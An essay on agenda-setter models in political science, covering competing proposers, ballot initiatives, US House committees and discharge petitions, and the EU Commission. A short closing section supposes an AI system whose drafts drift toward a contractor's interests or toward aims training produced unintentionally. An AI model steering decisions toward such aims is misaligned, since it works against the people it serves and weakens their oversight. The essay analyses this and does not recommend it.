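A rival that wants 50 can propose exactly that and beat anything higher, and neither setter wants to go lower. (Outcomes between 40 and 50 can also be equilibria. If each setter expects the other to propose 45, neither gains by proposing something else, because the voter will take the 45 anyway. Čopič and Katz describe an equilibrium in which both setters go as close to the chooser's ideal as they can while still preferring the result to the status quo. But both setters like 50 better than 45, so the voter has little reason to count on this.)

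If the rival wants 75, both setters propose 70, the most that the voter will accept, and she gains nothing. Adding more boards that want 100 doesn't help her either. She benefits from conflict between the proposers, so one opponent on the other side of 40 helps her more than any number of such boards.

Setters who agree about policy may still compete for something else, such as credit. If two boards both want a budget of 100 but each also wants the credit for writing it, they will keep undercutting each other until the proposal falls from 70 to 40. Two candidates who care only about winning office behave the same way, and economists had usually assumed this kind of competition.

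Rivalry can also prevent change. In one of Čopič and Katz's examples, a defense committee wants an invasion, a health committee wants to pay for care for the poor, and there is time for only one bill. Each committee would rather have no change than the other's plan. A scheduler, who must pick one of the committees' proposals, likes no change best and the invasion second best. If both committees propose their plans, the scheduler picks the invasion, so the health committee does better to propose no change, which the scheduler then picks. If a lottery decided which committee got the floor, one of the two plans would go ahead.

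### Taking turns

Proposers who take turns may put no pressure on each other. This is why a veto member who could never propose got nothing in Baron and Ferejohn's game, even though two other members could. If the first proposer's offer stayed open while the veto member heard the second's, the first would have to offer her about $99 of the $100 to have a chance of winning.

In that game, bargaining ends once a proposal passes. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) studies legislatures in which each proposal that passes becomes the status quo for the next one. Ali and colleagues' setter works under the same rule, but in these legislatures different members write the proposals.

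When the options lie along a single line, competition among proposers works well for the median voter. Her ideal point beats every alternative in a majority vote, so the legislature will adopt it if any proposer prefers it to what would otherwise happen. At least one proposer always will once a majority of the members get a turn to propose.

The result is very different for local projects that each benefit one member but cost everyone. Suppose five members each have a project worth $40 to them, and each project costs every member about $10. Member 5 proposes last. If nothing has passed by then, member 5 proposes a package of three projects, their own and those of members 1 and 2. Those three members gain about $10 each, and members 3 and 4 lose about $30 each.

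Member 3 anticipates this and, in the round before, proposes member 5's project alone. Members 3 and 4 vote for it because they would rather lose $10 than $30, and member 5 votes for it to gain $30 instead of $10. In the last round, member 5 leaves it in place, so everyone else ends up worse off than if the group had never met.

In the manuscript version of the article, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2004) proved that, under fairly weak conditions on costs and benefits, this is the only possible outcome when more than a bare majority of members get to propose. Wider proposal rights can therefore concentrate power. If member 5 had been the only proposer, members 1 and 2 would also have gained.

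In large groups, a few turns are usually enough for the last proposer to prevail. Suppose a random draw picks three proposers from 101 members, never the same one twice in a row, and everyone knows the order. Suppose also that no project costs as much as any two others together. By Bernheim and colleagues' formula, only the last proposer's project passes in at least 99.5% of the possible orders. If the same group divides a sum of money, the last proposer gets at least 98% of it in the equilibria that Bernheim and colleagues consider robust. Other equilibria give the last proposer as little as half, which is about what a proposer keeps in Baron and Ferejohn's game with a group of that size.

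An earlier working paper, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002), concluded that under these conditions the last proposal confers as much power as control of the whole agenda. That power may not survive if the process can stop without warning and nobody knows who will propose next. For local projects in a large group, however, it survives if members learn who each proposer will be one round ahead and have two rounds' notice of the last round. A veto would protect the member who held it, as in Ali and colleagues' model.

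### Rival proposers in the laboratory

*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared games with one proposer to games with many. In the ultimatum games, a single proposer typically offered the responder between 40% and 50% of the money. In the market game, nine proposers made offers at the same time to one responder, who could take or refuse the best one. Within a few rounds, the best offer in all four cities gave the responder almost the whole sum.

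Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion explains why people who insist on fairness in the ultimatum game accept such a lopsided result when several proposers compete. Suppose a proposer hates earning less than others, and his rival offers the responder $90 out of $100. If he offers $50, the responder takes the $90, leaving him with nothing and behind both of them. If he offers $91, he at least keeps $9. Unlike a lone responder, who can punish an unfair proposer by refusing, a proposer who holds back only gives the deal to his rival.

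The result does not seem peculiar to this experiment. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) lists it with several other market experiments that reached the predicted outcome even though one side took everything. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr found in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition* (2009) that adding even one competitor to one side of the market changed prices considerably.

These experiments all concern money, over which rival proposers are bound to conflict, so they provide little evidence about setters who want similar policies. Eavey's finding that merely duplicating a bureau was not enough is closer to that situation, and the model predicts it if both bureaus want the same thing.

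### What drafting costs

Even a small drafting cost can prevent competition over money. If drafting an offer costs $5, a second setter who expects the bidding to leave the winner with a dollar or two has no reason to make one. The first setter then has no rival and can go back to offering nothing.

Competition over policy is more robust, because a rival proposer cares about the outcome and not only about winning. Suppose the board announces its budget first, and the taxpayers' group then decides whether to pay for drafting a rival one. If the board proposes 50, the group can win with a budget just above 30 and bring spending almost 20 closer to what it wants. It will do this only if that gain is worth more to it than the cost of drafting.

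More generally, a budget of x lets the group win with anything just above 80 − x. If drafting costs the group as much as moving spending by c units is worth to it, the board can safely propose

40 + c/2

for costs of up to 40. A cost of 10 lets the board have 45, and a cost of 20 lets it have 50. Once the cost reaches 50, the board gets its monopoly outcome of 70. This gives one answer to the question from 1978: some of the setter's power survives, and how much depends on the barrier to entry. Romer and Rosenthal expected that groups wanting less spending would gain a lot from weakening the setter, but that organizing them could be very costly.

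Setters may also collude. Two setters dividing $100 could agree to offer the veto holder $1 and share the remaining $99. In a single round, either would do better by offering $2 and keeping $98. If they meet repeatedly and one breach ends the agreement permanently, two setters can sustain it when the discount factor is at least about one half. Ten setters would need a discount factor of about 0.9, because each gets a smaller share of the $99 and so gains more by breaking the agreement.

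If there is only one issue, setters on opposite sides of the voter cannot both gain from colluding, because any budget other than 40 is worse for one of them. With two issues, they might trade, each giving up its opposition on the issue it cares about less.

### Ballot initiatives as rival proposals

In California and several other states, citizens who collect enough signatures can put their own measure on the ballot. This ends the legislature's monopoly on proposals, but each measure is still a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Romer and Rosenthal thought their model suited such initiatives because putting another alternative before the voters is very expensive.

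Voters can infer something about a measure from the cost of proposing it. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) models a single setter who must pay to get a proposal onto the ballot. Voters know the status quo but not exactly what the proposal would do or what the setter wants. Suppose the campaign costs as much as a 20-unit policy change is worth to the setter. The setter will pay only for a change of at least 20 units, so a voter whose ideal point is less than 10 units from the status quo can safely vote No without reading the measure.

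Garrett and McCubbins (2008), in *When Voters Make Laws*, pointed out that research concluding that direct democracy produces the median voter's choice assumes several setters with competing proposals. Local bond votes usually have only one setter, such as a school board or a hospital district. Voters in San Diego County's Tri-City Medical District rejected a hospital bond in June 2006 and a similar one later that year. The second won about 65% of the vote but needed two-thirds. No rival offered them a smaller bond. The district considered moving its boundaries to include residents who might be more favorable.

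Having many setters does not help voters if they can't compare the proposals. A Californian may pay taxes to a city, a county, a school district and a water district, each of which can ask for its own bonds. If voters or lenders will tolerate only so much total debt, each body has a reason to ask before the others, even if it doesn't need the money yet. Garrett and McCubbins called this a "race to the polls." Because voters face the requests one at a time, an early request for something minor can use up money needed later for something more important.

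An initiative might change policy without reaching the ballot. In the example with drafting costs, the group never drafts anything, but the board comes down from 70 to 45 or 50 because the group might. Elisabeth Gerber tested this idea in *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (1996), using state laws on parental consent for abortions by minors. She found that in states that allowed initiatives, these laws were closer to what voters wanted.

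Other evidence is mixed. *Gun Behind the Door?* (Lascher, Hagen and Rochlin, 1996) looked at a wider range of policies and did not find that initiatives made states more responsive to public opinion. John Matsusaka found that states with initiatives spent less than others in the last decades of the twentieth century but more in its first half. Both of his results are consistent with the model, since a rival proposal pulls spending toward the level the median voter wants, whether it starts above or below that level. Most of the states that adopted the initiative are in the West, and they may differ from other states in ways that these comparisons don't fully account for.

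## Committees, amendments and vetoes in the US Congress

Committees and leaders in the US House of Representatives can keep a bill from coming to a vote, or allow a vote only on the version they wrote. These are separate powers and can lead to very different outcomes, though people often call both "agenda control."

### Blocking a bill and writing it

A 1983 article on committees by Denzau and Mackay distinguished the power to propose a bill from the power only to block one. Suppose the median member of the full House, or floor, wants to spend 50 on a program, and the committee in charge of it wants 80. No bill reaches the floor unless the committee sends one.

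Under an open rule, members will amend any bill until it provides 50, so the committee compares 50 with the status quo. If the status quo is 70, the committee prefers it to 50 and sends nothing. If the status quo is 10, the committee prefers 50, so it sends a bill and the floor gets what it wants. Under a closed rule with the same status quo of 10, the floor would have to choose between the committee's bill and 10. It would accept anything up to 90, so the committee gets 80.

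| Status quo | Committee can block, floor can amend | Committee can block, floor can't amend | Floor writes the bill, committee can veto it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 |

When the status quo is 10, the committee gains nothing from the right to block, and the closed rule moves spending 30 closer to the committee's preferred level. The committee's whole advantage comes from the right to block when the status quo is 70.

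The last row shows how blocking can hurt both sides. The committee would like to cut spending from 100 to 80, and the floor would welcome the cut. But the committee can't stop the floor from amending the bill to cut spending to 50, so it sends no bill. Here the floor would gain by giving up its right to amend, even if the committee had no information that the floor lacked.

### Where committees get their power

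A House majority can change the rules of the House, so it is not obvious why it would tolerate a committee that blocks what it wants. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), by Shepsle and Weingast, offers an explanation based on the end of the legislative process. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they may send it to a conference, where members of both chambers write a common text. The House's conferees usually come from the committee that handled the bill, and the House can't amend the text they bring back.

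Suppose the status quo is 40 and the floor amends the committee's bill to 50. If the Senate's conferees agree, the House's conferees can return with a bill at 60, which the floor likes at least as much as 40. If the status quo is instead 70, and members force a bill out of the committee and set it at 50, the conferees can let the bill die. Members who foresee this have little reason to fight the committee, which would help explain why they so seldom tried to force bills out.

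Krehbiel replied the same year that the floor doesn't have to let committees make the final decision. The House can accept the Senate's version and skip the conference, or it can instruct its conferees, whom the Speaker appoints. A committee that gets what it wants in conference may therefore be doing only what a majority is willing to allow. Conferences have also become rare since then, so this mechanism can explain little of what committees achieve today.

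In 2006 Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel questioned whether legislatures should want gatekeeping. They compared it with an ordinary veto, under which the floor writes the bill and the committee can only kill it afterward. As the last column of the table shows, the results differ only in the row where the status quo is 100. Under the veto, the floor can propose 60 there, which is as good for the committee as 100. At 61 the floor and the committee would both be strictly better off than under gatekeeping. A legislature that chose its own rules should therefore prefer the veto.

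One survey of governmental institutions found that written gatekeeping rights were rare or nonexistent. House committees don't strictly have such a right, because 218 members can take a bill away from them. But a survey of written rights can't measure how often blocking happens in practice. Going around a committee takes time, and members of the majority party who try it have to defy their own leaders.

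### Control by the majority party

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Cox and McCubbins describe the majority party as a cartel whose members hold the important committee posts and control the floor schedule. The party uses this control mainly to keep bills that most of its members would oppose off the floor.

They tested this by counting *rolls*. A party is rolled when a bill passes although most of the party's members voted against it. Suppose the floor median is 50, the majority party's median member wants 70, the minority's wants 20, and existing policies are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If parties had no influence, the floor would move every policy to 50. The majority party would be rolled whenever the existing policy was between 50 and 90, or 40% of the time, and the minority would be rolled 50% of the time. If the majority's leaders could keep bills off the floor, they would do so for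 any bill to change a policy between 50 and 90. The majority would then never be rolled, and the minority would be rolled on five of every six remaining bills.

Cox and McCubbins examined House votes on final passage back to the 1870s and found that the majority party was rolled, meaning that most of its members voted against a bill that passed, on only a few percent of them. The minority party was rolled far more often.

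Krehbiel objected that a gap of this kind can appear without any party control, because the majority's median member is usually closer to the floor median. If that member wanted 60 in the example, the majority would be rolled 20% of the time and the minority still 50%. This alone would not bring the majority's roll rate down to a few percent, but the position of the status quo could. If the other party had been in power for years and left every policy between 0 and 50, the new majority would never be rolled, whether or not its leaders blocked anything. Party control would produce low roll rates, but nobody observes the status quo behind each bill well enough to rule out this other explanation.

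### What the power is worth

Spending on local projects is easier to measure than the position of a bill. Knight (2005), in *Estimating the Value of Proposal Power*, looked at the transportation projects that Congress gave to each district in 1991 and 1998. Members of the committee that wrote the legislation got more project money for their districts than other members did, as Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts.

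One objection is that members whose districts badly need roads will try to join that committee, and might have gotten more money anyway. Knight used statistical methods meant to remove such differences in demand, and also considered whether party or expertise could explain the pattern. The model also makes a more exact prediction, that a proposer will offer other members only what a refusal would be worth to them, but support for this was mixed. In laboratory committees, proposers also did better than other members, but not by the predicted amount.

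In *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016), Berry and Fowler compared the same legislators before and after they gained or lost a committee post, which controls for lasting differences between districts. They found that an ordinary seat on a powerful committee brought a district little or no extra federal spending, but that chairing one of the subcommittees that write the annual spending bills did bring more. This fits a narrow reading of the setter model, since the chair usually writes the first draft and the other members react to it.

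It doesn't necessarily contradict Knight. Formulas fix much of federal spending, and committee members can't easily steer it, whereas a highway bill lists projects one by one. Legislators also tend to become chairs late in their careers, by which time they may have gained influence in other ways.

Kiewiet and McCubbins found that the president's veto restrains spending but can't raise it. They compared the president's budget requests for individual agencies with what Congress gave those agencies in the decades after the Second World War. The requests are an imperfect measure of what presidents want, since a president who hopes for 100 might ask for 120. The result also depends on what happens when no bill passes. Suppose the president wants 100, Congress wants 40, and a veto would leave spending at last year's level of 60. The president could then block the cut but still couldn't get more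 than 60. In fact, most agencies have to close many of their operations if their annual funding runs out. Congress can avoid that with a temporary extension, but the president has to sign the extension too.

### Closed rules in today's House

For most major bills, the House Rules Committee writes a special rule, a resolution that determines which amendments members may offer. The Speaker picks nine of the committee's 13 members. According to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* (2026), the committee banned all floor amendments on about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor in 2025. It issued 95 closed rules that year, compared with 115 in the previous two years combined. The last fully open rule was in 2014.

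The 84% excludes the many less controversial House bills that go to the floor under suspension of the rules, which needs a two-thirds majority. Members can't offer amendments from the floor to those bills either, so excluding them doesn't overstate how rarely members can offer amendments.

The House Rules Committee can also choose which amendments to allow, instead of setting a fully open or fully closed rule. It blocked about 58% of the amendments members submitted under the Republican majorities of 2011 to 2019, and about 54% under the Democratic majorities of 2019 to 2023. The share rose to 68% in the next Congress and about 80% in 2025. Members had begun submitting far more amendments, which could explain some of the increase, but the share kept rising in 2025 even as submissions slowed.

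Republican leaders told Bloomberg Government that a party with a majority of only a few seats has to be careful about what comes to a vote, and that some bills attract no amendments or can't be amended. Gilligan and Krehbiel explain closed rules as a way to reward a committee for learning about its subject. That reason seems to apply less well here, because in their model the committee that does the research also writes the bill. Casey Burgat, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued that committees have less reason to work out compromises when party leaders run the process.

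The House has to adopt each special rule by majority vote before it takes effect, so a rule is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Members of the majority party used to accept these offers almost automatically. *How Donald Trump Stole Congress* (2025), by the House Rules Committee's Democratic staff, counts nine rules defeated between 2023 and 2025, after more than 20 years without a defeat. The document is partisan, but its count of closed rules matches Bloomberg Government's. It also describes leaders making deals during a vote to save a rule, so some members got concessions by threatening to vote against it.

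### Going around the leadership

A *discharge petition* lets a majority of the House take a bill away from a committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026), the bill must have been in committee for at least 30 legislative days, which are days when the House meets. If 218 members sign, one of them can call for a vote after another seven legislative days.

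If members use a discharge petition to bring up the bill itself, the House considers it under its ordinary rules, which leave some room for amendments. Increasingly, members write a special rule for the bill and discharge that instead, so they can decide which amendments to allow. Both kinds of petition overcome the committee's power to block a bill, but the second also gives its drafters power over what the bill says.

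Suppose the status quo is 70, the drafters want 20, and the last member they need wants 50. If the floor could amend the bill, it would settle on 50. If the drafters' rule bans amendments, that member will accept anything down to 30, so the drafters can get 30. A member who signs a petition to escape one take-it-or-leave-it offer may therefore be accepting another, although anyone who dislikes the new offer can start a rival petition.

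Something similar happened with health insurance subsidies. According to the Democratic staff, four Republicans signed a petition to extend the subsidies only after the Rules Committee had blocked every Republican amendment on the subject. They could not amend their own party's health bill, but their signatures brought the Democrats' three-year extension to the floor, where it passed in January 2026.

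Discharge petitions seldom worked in the past. Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the Rules Committee, cites a count of 563 filed between 1931 and 2002, of which the House adopted 26. Four reached 218 signatures in 2025, and by May 20, 2026, eight had done so in this Congress, a record according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026). The Republican majority was so small that a petition could succeed if all the Democrats and a few Republicans signed it. In June, for example, the House voted 218 to 214 to bring up aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia, with six Republicans in favor (Bloomberg Government's *House Advances Russia, Ukraine Vote in End-Run Around Speaker* (2026)).

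A bill that passes the House through a discharge petition can still stall in the Senate. The Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* (2026) reported in June that six of the eight discharge petitions had led to bills or resolutions passing the House. As of May, only one had produced a law, and several others were stuck in the Senate.

The leadership can also resist within the House. After 218 members signed a petition to let new parents vote by proxy, the House set the petition aside in favor of a weaker arrangement. The leadership can also recess the House, which delays a vote because the waiting periods count only legislative days. AP's *Speaker Johnson recesses the House early*, from September 2026, reported that the House had lost a net 24 of its scheduled days that year, about a quarter of the total. The early recess left Representative Thomas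 Massie without a vote on releasing more of the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Massie's petition reached 218 signatures in November. ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) noted that all four Republicans who signed were about to leave Congress, so they had less to fear from their leaders. WSB Radio's *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill* (2026) reported that the House passed the bill by 419 to 4 on December 1. The first Epstein files bill, whose petition was the only one that had led to a law by May, had passed the House by 427 to 1 in November 2025.

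More than 200 members who had not signed the second petition voted for the bill once it reached the floor. Some may have supported it all along but not wanted to defy the Speaker, and others may have opposed it but not wanted to be seen voting No. In either case, keeping a bill off the floor spares members a public choice. Most Republicans voted Yes both times, so roll rates include neither of these defeats for the leadership.

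## The European Commission's sole right to propose EU laws

In the European Union, only the Commission can propose most laws, whereas any member of the US House of Representatives can introduce a bill. The Commission is the EU's executive body, and voters do not elect its members. The Council, where ministers represent the national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament must then both agree on the text.

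Under Article 17(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), the EU may adopt a legislative act only on the basis of a Commission proposal, unless the treaties provide otherwise. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal under Articles 225 and 241 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016). The Commission can decline, but it must give its reasons.

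Ministers in the Council usually approve a law by *qualified majority*, which means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. But they can change the Commission's text only if they all agree. Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains this rule, with exceptions for budget matters and for the last stage of negotiations with Parliament. Under the same article, the Commission can change its proposal at any time until the Council has acted.

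### Why it matters that amending is harder than accepting

Suppose seven ministers want 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the status quo is 0, and a law needs five votes. The Commission wants 8. Each minister accepts anything up to twice their ideal point, so the fifth vote must come from the minister who wants 3 and accepts up to 6. The Commission proposes 6 and it passes, although the median minister wants 4. The five ministers with the lowest ideal points all prefer 5, but the other two prefer 6, and either of them can block an amendment from 6 to 5.

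If five votes were also enough to amend, those five ministers would replace 6 with 5. They would go no lower, because only four of them want less than 5. The table shows the most the Commission can get under different amendment rules, for this status quo and a worse one.

| Votes needed to amend | Outcome if the status quo is 0 | Outcome if the status quo is −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
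| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 |

When the status quo is −2, the minister who wants 3 would accept anything up to 8. But if the Commission proposed 8, all seven ministers would prefer 7 and could amend the proposal together. So even under unanimity, the Commission can't get more than the most ambitious government wants.

The Commission's proposal needs the support of five ministers to pass, but ministers can amend it only if they all agree. One minister who wants at least as much as the Commission has proposed is therefore enough to prevent an amendment.

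Ministers can still change a proposal without unanimity if the Commission agrees. Poptcheva (2015), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the Commission often amends its proposals implicitly. If the Commission will accept 5, it can propose 5 itself, and five votes are then enough to pass it.

### Parliament as a conditional agenda setter

From 1987, the *cooperation procedure* let Parliament suggest changes to a text on which ministers had already agreed. If the Commission adopted these changes, ministers could accept the new text by qualified majority but, as with other Commission proposals, could alter it only unanimously. In *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, Tsebelis (1994) calls Parliament's power conditional because it depended on the Commission endorsing the changes.

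Suppose the Commission has proposed 4 because it wrongly believed ministers would not accept more, and the ministers have agreed. Parliament wants 8, so it changes the text to 6, and the Commission endorses the change. Five ministers will accept 6 if the alternative is no law. They can't restore 4, because the ministers who want 6 and 7 would object. Parliament has moved the law by 2 even though the ministers cast the final vote. If the Commission had really wanted 4, it would have rejected the change and Parliament would have achieved nothing.

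Moser (1996), in *The European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, objected that Tsebelis had either left the analysis incomplete or misstated the decision rules, and that an accurate model of the procedure gave considerably different results. The example shows one difficulty. A Commission that wanted at least 6 and knew that ministers would accept it would have proposed 6 at the start, leaving Parliament with nothing to add.

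Tsebelis (1996), in *More on the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, replied that Moser had misunderstood the strategic effect of the unanimity rule, and that his model allowed for only one issue and assumed complete information. In the example, Parliament has something to offer because the Commission misjudged the ministers, which could not happen under complete information. With several issues, Parliament might also add a provision that five ministers will accept and about which the Commission has no strong opinion.

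Researchers disagree about whether EU politics fits on a single line. According to König and Poeter (2001), some place the three institutions on a scale from more to less European integration, while others argue that the positions vary from issue to issue. Moser's assumptions look more reasonable if the first group is right. I don't think complete information is a safe assumption in either case, since the Commission has to predict the reactions of many governments.

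### Did a veto make Parliament stronger?

In 1994 the *co-decision procedure* gave Parliament a veto over laws in several fields. If Parliament and the Council disagreed, they sent delegations to a *conciliation committee* to negotiate a joint text. If the committee failed to agree, the Council could reaffirm its own text, which became law unless a majority of all members of Parliament rejected it.

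Parliament had therefore gained a veto, but ministers could now make it a final offer. In the example, they could reaffirm 4, and a Parliament that wants 8 would accept because 4 is better than 0. Under the old procedure, Parliament could have had 6 with the Commission's help. Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett argued for this reason that the reform had reduced Parliament's influence. Scully (1997) published a rejoinder in *The European Parliament and Co-Decision*, and Rasmussen (2000) described a continuing debate over whether each reform since 1987 had added to Parliament's power.

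Whether Parliament lost influence depends partly on what it wanted. An unconditional veto was clearly valuable on subjects where Parliament preferred existing law to anything the ministers would offer. The claim that it had lost influence applies to subjects where it wanted more change than the ministers did, and depends on Parliament giving in and accepting 4.

Hix (2002), in *Constitutional agenda-setting through discretion in rule interpretation*, argued that Parliament could resist because the treaty left gaps and governments were unsure how its rules would work. Parliament interpreted the rules to its own advantage and threatened not to cooperate unless governments accepted its interpretation. In 1999, the Treaty of Amsterdam removed the ministers' right to reaffirm their text. Parliament had acted like a president who vetoes an acceptable bill to get better offers later, but it was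 bargaining over the procedure for all later laws.

Conciliation also weakened the Commission. König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) pointed out that Parliament and the Council have equally sized delegations and that both must approve the joint text under a closed rule. The Council can approve that text by qualified majority because Article 293 exempts this stage from the unanimity rule.

Suppose the Commission proposes 6, and Parliament, which wants 4, amends the text to 5. If the Commission objects, the Council can approve the amendment only unanimously, and the ministers who want 6 and 7 will block it. But the bill then goes to conciliation, where five ministers and Parliament can agree on 5 without the Commission. If Parliament instead wants 8, it has no reason to ask for less than 6, so 6 stands. The unanimity rule therefore protects the Commission's text much better when Parliament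 wants at least as much as the Commission does.

### Closed negotiations and the threat to withdraw

Few laws now need this full procedure. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the text in *trilogues*, closed meetings that the treaties do not provide for. Parliament and the Council then vote on the compromise. They could still amend it, but that would reopen the deal, so most members face something close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer from their own negotiators.

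The Commission attends trilogues mainly as a mediator, but it can also threaten to withdraw its proposal. The treaties don't expressly give it the right to do so. The Court of Justice dealt with the limits of that right in *Council v Commission* (2015), a dispute over macro-financial assistance, which is loans and grants to countries outside the EU that have trouble paying for imports and foreign debts.

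Parliament and the Council had been approving this aid one country at a time, through the ordinary legislative procedure. In July 2011 the Commission proposed a general law under which it would decide each case itself, supervised by national representatives. Parliament and the Council both thought this gave them too little control, but they disagreed at first about what to do instead. In January 2013 the Commission offered a working paper to reconcile the three positions. At the next trilogue, Parliament and the Council agreed to keep approving each case through ordinary legislation.

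The Commission warned in February and again in April that it might withdraw its proposal. It did so on May 8, when a final agreement was very close. The Council sued, and ten member states supported it. They argued that if the Commission could withdraw a proposal whenever it disliked the amendments, it would have a veto over legislation, and the Council's right to amend proposals unanimously would be worth little.

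The judges upheld the withdrawal but set limits. The Commission may withdraw a proposal only before the Council has acted, and it must explain its reasons to Parliament and the Council. If they challenge the decision, the Commission must support those reasons with convincing evidence or arguments. It can justify a withdrawal by showing that the planned amendments would defeat the proposal's purpose, but it must first take account of the concerns behind them. In this case, the main purpose was to speed up aid by ending case-by-case legislation, which the amendment would have kept.

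The Court insisted that the Commission's power to withdraw a proposal is not a right of veto, but it can come close to one when the Commission considers a law worse than none. The Commission is in one respect better placed than a US House committee that keeps a bill from the floor for fear of amendments, because the Commission can see the amendments before deciding whether to withdraw.

In the example with seven ministers, a threat to withdraw the proposal would not be credible and would achieve nothing, because the Commission wants 8, the status quo is 0, and even a law at 1 is an improvement. In the dispute over aid, the Commission apparently preferred the existing arrangements to the amended law, so it had reason to carry out its threat. Parliament and the Council either doubted the threat or cared too much about keeping control to give way.

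Researchers disagree about whether trilogues have made it easier to rewrite Commission proposals. Laloux's *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission’s success in legislative negotiations* sets out both sides. Direct contact lets Parliament and the Council agree on changes without the Commission as a go-between. But trilogues also tend to produce agreements early, when the Commission can still withdraw its proposal and Parliament and the Council have not yet publicly committed themselves to amendments.

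In *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union* (2017), Cross and Hermansson measured how much proposals changed before becoming law. Laloux reports that they found amendments were more likely to succeed after informal negotiations, whereas a 2018 study by Kreppel found no robust effect.

Laloux suspected that uncontroversial laws had distorted comparisons between laws passed with and without trilogues. Suppose that disputed proposals have 40% of their words changed, with or without trilogues, and that uncontroversial ones have 5% changed. If all the laws passed with trilogues are disputed, but half of those passed without them are uncontroversial, the averages are 40% and 22.5%. Trilogues will then seem to cause more rewriting although they make no difference.

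Uncontroversial laws made up 19% of Laloux's sample, which covered laws adopted under co-decision from 1999 to 2016. After separating these laws from the rest, Laloux concluded that trilogues had not reduced the Commission's ability to preserve its text. The comparison still can't fully isolate the effect of trilogues, because negotiators may choose them for different kinds of dispute. Laloux controlled for signs of conflict such as the time Parliament took to reach a position, but these are rough measures.

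### How much of the Commission's proposal survives

*One agenda-setter or many* (Rauh, 2021) compared 2,237 Commission proposals with the laws that resulted over 23 years. It counted the word changes needed to turn one text into the other and adjusted for length, giving a score from 0 to 1 that is roughly the chance that any given word in the proposal changed. Laloux notes that, by this measure, proposals have been amended more over time. Even so, most of the wording in recent EU laws comes from the Commission's proposals, though less of it does when the institutions are in conflict.

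Counting the words changed in a proposal can miss the most important changes. The amendment that ended the proposed law on macro-financial assistance would have changed only a few words, replacing one procedure in a single article, but the Commission thought it left the proposal without a purpose.

Text can also survive because the Commission wrote what others wanted. Rauh found that proposals were more likely to remain unchanged if they were simpler, involved Parliament less, and came from an experienced department that had coordinated well with the rest of the Commission. Experience may help a department judge what will pass. In the seven-minister example, a well-informed Commission that wants 8 proposes 6, and one that wants 4 proposes 4. Ministers leave both proposals unchanged, so both score 0, but only the first moves the law away from the median minister's position.

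Other researchers have therefore looked at the Commission's aims. Kreppel and Oztas distinguish a *technical* agenda setter, which drafts proposals, from a *political* one, which gets the policies it wants. Their *Leading the Band or Just Playing the Tune* (2017) covered 2000 to 2011 and concluded that the Commission's influence on policy was comparatively weak despite its sole right to propose laws.

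*European Commission's Agenda-setting Influence*, a JCMS summary of an article by the same authors, reports that nearly 60% of the initiatives the Commission highlighted in its annual work programs between 2000 and 2014 became law. That is well below the success rate of most national governments in the EU. An initiative's chance of success fell by more than 30% when it did not match a publicly announced priority of another institution, and it fell further when the Commission tried to take the EU into a new policy area.

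Still, almost 40% of the successful initiatives, or roughly 24 of every 100 highlighted, became law although no other main institution had publicly made them a priority. The Commission may have persuaded the others, or they may only have had no objection. It is also unclear how much the lower success rate counts against the Commission's power. A setter needs the consent of others for every proposal, so it will do better on subjects where they want change too. How much it gains on those subjects depends on what the laws contain.

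The *European Council*, where the heads of national governments meet, also influences the choice of subjects by setting general guidelines for the EU. Many researchers have asked whether it has replaced the Commission as the main agenda setter. Bocquillon and Kassim argue in *Setting the EU's agenda in time of crises* that this debate rests on a mistaken view of how the two institutions interact.

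Choosing the subject of a law also gives less control than writing the proposal. Parliament called for a general law on macro-financial assistance in 2003. The Commission cited that request when it proposed one in 2011, but its proposal would have ended Parliament's right to approve each grant of aid.

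## What the models predict if AI systems draft every option

The Commission's monopoly on proposals comes from a treaty. An AI system could gain a similar position without any legal right if the people who approve its drafts stopped writing their own.

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to plan its road repairs. The council wants to spend 40. The contractor that set up the system earns a fee on every project, and the system's drafts tend toward spending 100. The council can only approve or refuse a plan. If it refuses, its own staff plan the repairs by hand and finish enough of the planning to spend 35. The council therefore accepts nothing above 45, which is as far from 40 as 35 is, so it gets a plan close to what it wants.

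### Who the setter is

Saying that the system "wants" 100 means only that its drafts tend toward 100. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, distinguishes three levels of control over that tendency. The vendor trains the model, the organization that uses it writes instructions and designs the workflow, and the user words the request. The organization and the user can shift the system's recommendations only within the range the vendor's training allows.

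*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interest of its own in gaining authority, so real power moves to whoever designs and configures it. In that case, s is the designer's ideal point. If training has instead produced aims that nobody chose, s is the system's own ideal point. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the council can dismiss a contractor, while it can't retrain the vendor's model.

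People may also keep control of the subject while an AI system does all the drafting. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes AI agents that produce legal proposals and a list of articles that need human arbitration. It leaves open who decides what the agents debate, and whoever decides this has a form of gatekeeping power.

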